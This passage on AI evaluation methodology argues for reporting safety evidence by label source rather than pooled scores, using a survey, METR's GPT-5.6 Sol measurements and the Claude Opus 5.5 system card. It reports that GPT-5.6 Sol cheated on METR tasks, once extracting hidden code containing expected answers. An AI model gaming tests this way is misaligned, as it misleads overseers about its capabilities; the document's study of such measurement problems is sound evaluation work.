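In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 primary studies on whether tests of language models measure what they are supposed to. They kept 24 other documents, such as system cards and policy papers, on a separate list, and used 11 of them for context. In their view, a system card can be authoritative about the tests a developer says it ran, but it is not independent evidence that the developer's model is safer than others. They did not calculate an average effect across the primary studies, because the studies used different benchmarks, attacks and judges.

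The survey then compares ten models on seven scores from 0 to 1, taken from public sources. One score measures capability, and four measure behaviour: resistance to a single jailbreak attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy. The other two, transparency and auditability, measure what developers disclose. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that authors should report capability, behaviour and disclosure as separate layers rather than combine them into one safety score.

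The paper's data support this advice. Gemini 3 leads Mistral Large 3 by 0.04 on the average of the four behavioural scores (0.695 against 0.655) and by 0.14 on the average of all six safety scores. Most of the larger gap therefore reflects what the two developers disclose, not how their models behave. The paper still reports a range for the six-score average, from 0.428 to 0.775, which is somewhat inconsistent with its own recommendation.

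The ten-model comparison is also unclear about where its scores come from. The main table marks 13 of the 70 scores as estimates, but a separate table on source availability classes 27 as estimated and another five as mixed. For resistance to 100 jailbreak attempts, the main table marks only one score as an estimate, while the other table classes eight of the ten as estimated, including the two highest, 0.52 for Llama 4 and 0.48 for Mistral Large 3. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the two classifications as distinct, but someone who saw only the main table could conclude that tests had shown these two models to be the most resistant, when both scores may be indirect estimates. A table of results should show the origin of each number beside it.

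### Three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

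| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success by permitted means |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the attempts that remain |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Success by any means |

All three figures come from the same runs of the same model, scored by three different rules, so they belong to one tier. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which rule is right, because the rules measure different things.

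Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model with a long horizon. Such tasks are already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

The 11.3-hour figure has the best claim to be the main result because it comes from METR's standard rule, which was not chosen to suit this model, but it may still be inaccurate. Some attempts that METR counted as failures might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case the figure understates what the model can do. Undetected cheating would count as success under all three rules. The post doesn't give the number of detected cases or explain who or what identified them.

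METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This approach is reasonable when the planned measurement fails, but it makes METR's judgement depend partly on the developer's own numbers.

### A table without a total row

These cases suggest reporting mixed evidence in a simple table with no total row. Each tier gets its own row, or one row per scoring rule if several rules are plausible. Every row gives the label source, the number of labelled outputs and an interval calculated from that row's data alone.

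Before collecting data, researchers decide which row will answer the main question and what to do if that row fails, for example if the experts can't judge a quarter of the answers. The text describes any disagreement between rows that could change the conclusion, and the abstract names the tier behind its headline figure.

In the invented example below, a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers about medicines in ordinary use. In August, it decided that its main estimate would come from pharmacists' labels on a random sample of September's conversations.

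| Evidence | Label source | Outputs labelled | Harmful | 95% interval | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of September's conversations | Two pharmacists, with a third to settle disagreements | 400 | 12 (3.0%) | 1.7% to 5.2% | Main answer |
| Larger random sample that includes those 400 | LLM judge, version 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 (9.0%) | 8.6% to 9.4% | Tracking changes between months |
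| Corrected estimate from the two samples | Judge's labels, corrected with the pharmacists' | 20,000 and 400 | 2.8% | 1.2% to 4.3% | Check on the main answer |
| New prompts written to provoke harmful answers | LLM judge, version 2 | 500 | 110 (22.0%) | 18.6% to 25.8% | Behaviour under attack |
| Confirmed complaints from users | Support staff | 14 | 14 | None, because the denominator is unknown | Finding new kinds of failure |

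A sentence like this should accompany the table:

> Pharmacists judged 3.0% of a random sample of September's conversations harmful (12 of 400; 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). The LLM judge flagged 9.0% of a larger sample. Its rate is probably higher because of false alarms, which made up 30 of its 40 flags on the conversations the pharmacists also read.

The abstract could shorten this to "pharmacists judged 3.0% of sampled conversations harmful". "3% of answers are harmful" would be too short, because it omits who judged the conversations and what kind of conversations they were.

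A total row would show a harmful share of about 9%, close to the judge's rate, because the judge supplied about 98% of the labels. It would also count 400 conversations twice and mix ordinary use with deliberate attacks.

The judge's row has the narrowest interval in the table, but the pharmacists' labels suggest that its rate is about three times too high. An interval usually reflects only sampling error, so readers need to see the label source beside it to know what else could be wrong. Authors who use the grading sheet from the previous section can add a column for each row's grade.

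### Five results from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes most of its safety results in words. The table below puts four of these results into the same form, along with a safety claim from the introduction to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The last two columns cover only what the executive summary or the announcement's introduction states alongside the result. Fuller detail belongs in the body of the card, but many readers will see only the summary.

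| Result | Evidence | Label source stated with the result | Numbers stated with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of any model so far | Behavioural audit in simulated scenarios | "Automated", with no grader named | "Thousands" of scenarios, but no score |
| Slightly fewer harmless responses than Claude Opus 5 | Single requests | None | None |
| Slightly lower election-integrity results than Claude Opus 5 | Standard evaluations | None | "Within the margin of error", with no margin given |
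| Lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models tested | Agent tasks, without the extra safeguards used in production | None | None |
| No sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Internal measures | None | The 2× threshold, but no measured value |

The missing label sources matter most where the card compares Opus 5.5 with an older model. The small drop in harmless responses came mainly from requests about illegal substances, and it could reflect a change in the model, a new grader or a revised policy. *Section 8*, an unofficial online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, attributes a much larger change to updated graders. It reports that appropriate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 94% for Mythos Preview. If the summary is right, the 30-point rise is not a reliable measure of how much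 the two models differ.

The phrase "within the margin of error" is useful but incomplete for the election-integrity results. If the margin covers only the choice of test questions, a grader that treats the two models differently could still have created the gap or hidden a larger one.

Opus 5.5 had the best audit score to date, but on the agent tasks it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. These results are compatible because the audit and the agent tasks measure different things. The announcement describes the audit as a test of alignment and says that the model became much less likely to exceed the limits set for it. The agent tasks measure how the model responds when a user wants something harmful. It also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, so it may refuse less in general. A combined safety score would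 let the good audit result offset the low refusal rate, although the two call for different responses from the developer.

The result about the pace of development needs a second row for outside evidence. Anthropic's summary says that external testing produced findings consistent with its own. In a September summary of its tests of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) says its part of that testing involved five tasks, with access to the model over 10 business days. METR adds that it did not set out to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent" is therefore accurate, but a reader could easily take it for more confirmation than METR offered. The row should also state that METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text, since this affects how independent the evidence is.

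Naming the source of the labels need not make a summary much longer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from an earlier Anthropic card about a "model-graded" check on a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. From this, readers learn what kind of grader Anthropic used, how many transcripts it graded and how the company chose them. A complete entry would also name the grading model.

### Objections to separate reporting

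The five rows often lead to the same decision, although a manager who has to approve a model for release may find one number more useful. If the developer of the medicines chatbot had set a limit of 10% harmful conversations in ordinary use, the chatbot would pass on both the pharmacists' and the judge's results. With a limit of 5%, it would fail on the judge's rate, while the pharmacists' interval would extend just above the limit. The manager would then know that a few hundred more pharmacist labels could settle the question. With a pooled rate of 9%, the chatbot would have failed the 5% limit because of the judge's false alarms.

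A report can also end in a single verdict without merging its numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately for eight claims about misalignment, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then gives an overall assessment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Since Anthropic named those incidents as the reason, readers can dispute how much weight it gave them, which they couldn't do if it had only reported an average of test scores and incident counts. However, "low" can mean different things to different people, and the company is judging its own models.

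Selective quotation is a more serious worry. When a table reports five results, people with something to sell will prefer to quote the best one. The coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly reassuring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and The Decoder all explained that the result depended on how METR counted cheating. But the disagreement was the news in that case, so reporters had good reason to mention it. Companies have different incentives. The opening paragraphs of Anthropic's announcement mention the best audit result to date but not the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests.

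Merging the results would leave the same temptation, because authors would still choose how to merge them. The historical comparisons have a simple average of 5.7 points but an average of 3.7 when weighted by tasks, so an author could make the plugin skill look better or worse by choosing between them. Readers who saw only the chosen average couldn't tell that the author had made this choice. With separate rows and a main result fixed in advance, they can at least see when someone quotes a different row.

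Small expert samples are good at exposing large judge errors, so the objection that expert tiers are often too small to be useful holds only for some questions. The 120 physician labels in Afrasyab's clinical study were too few to rank similar models, but they were enough to show that the judge's rate was far too high.

Small expert-labelled samples are much less useful for rare harms. If experts find no harmful answers among 120, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, they would need to find none in about 3,000, and few projects can afford that many expert labels. Experts can instead read a larger share of the outputs that an LLM judge flags than of the rest, if the authors reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If the expert sample is still too small to answer the question, the authors should report its results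 anyway and say that it is too small.

Reporting results separately loses little information, because readers who have the rate and sample size for each row can still combine the rows later. They couldn't recover the separate rates from a pooled rate alone. Separate rows do give up some precision if the report doesn't also include a corrected estimate. In the medicines example, the corrected estimate has a slightly narrower interval than the pharmacists' labels alone, 3.1 percentage points wide instead of 3.5. This is a reason to add the corrected row while keeping the others.

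Ulurmak and Kurban had good reason not to average across all 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, but that reason doesn't apply to every subset. Small groups of these studies may share the same attack, model and judge, and an average within such a group could be more informative than the individual results.

A single summary is easiest to defend when the results it combines estimate the same quantity and their label sources make similar errors. For example, two teams of pharmacists who apply the same criteria to random samples of the same conversations can merge their labels after checking that their rates differ by no more than chance would explain. Merging judge and expert labels is also fairly harmless if the two nearly always agree, as they did in *TAF-MED*. When they don't, a corrected rate can serve as the summary if the experts labelled a suitable random sample.

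A composite score that combines different harms needs another justification, because no statistical method can determine how many privacy leaks are as bad as one dangerous medical answer. Ulurmak and Kurban say the weights should come from the decision at hand. A hospital that considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless referral could reasonably rank chatbots by a score that uses those weights. It should also publish both error rates, so that a hospital with more crowded emergency rooms can apply its own weights.
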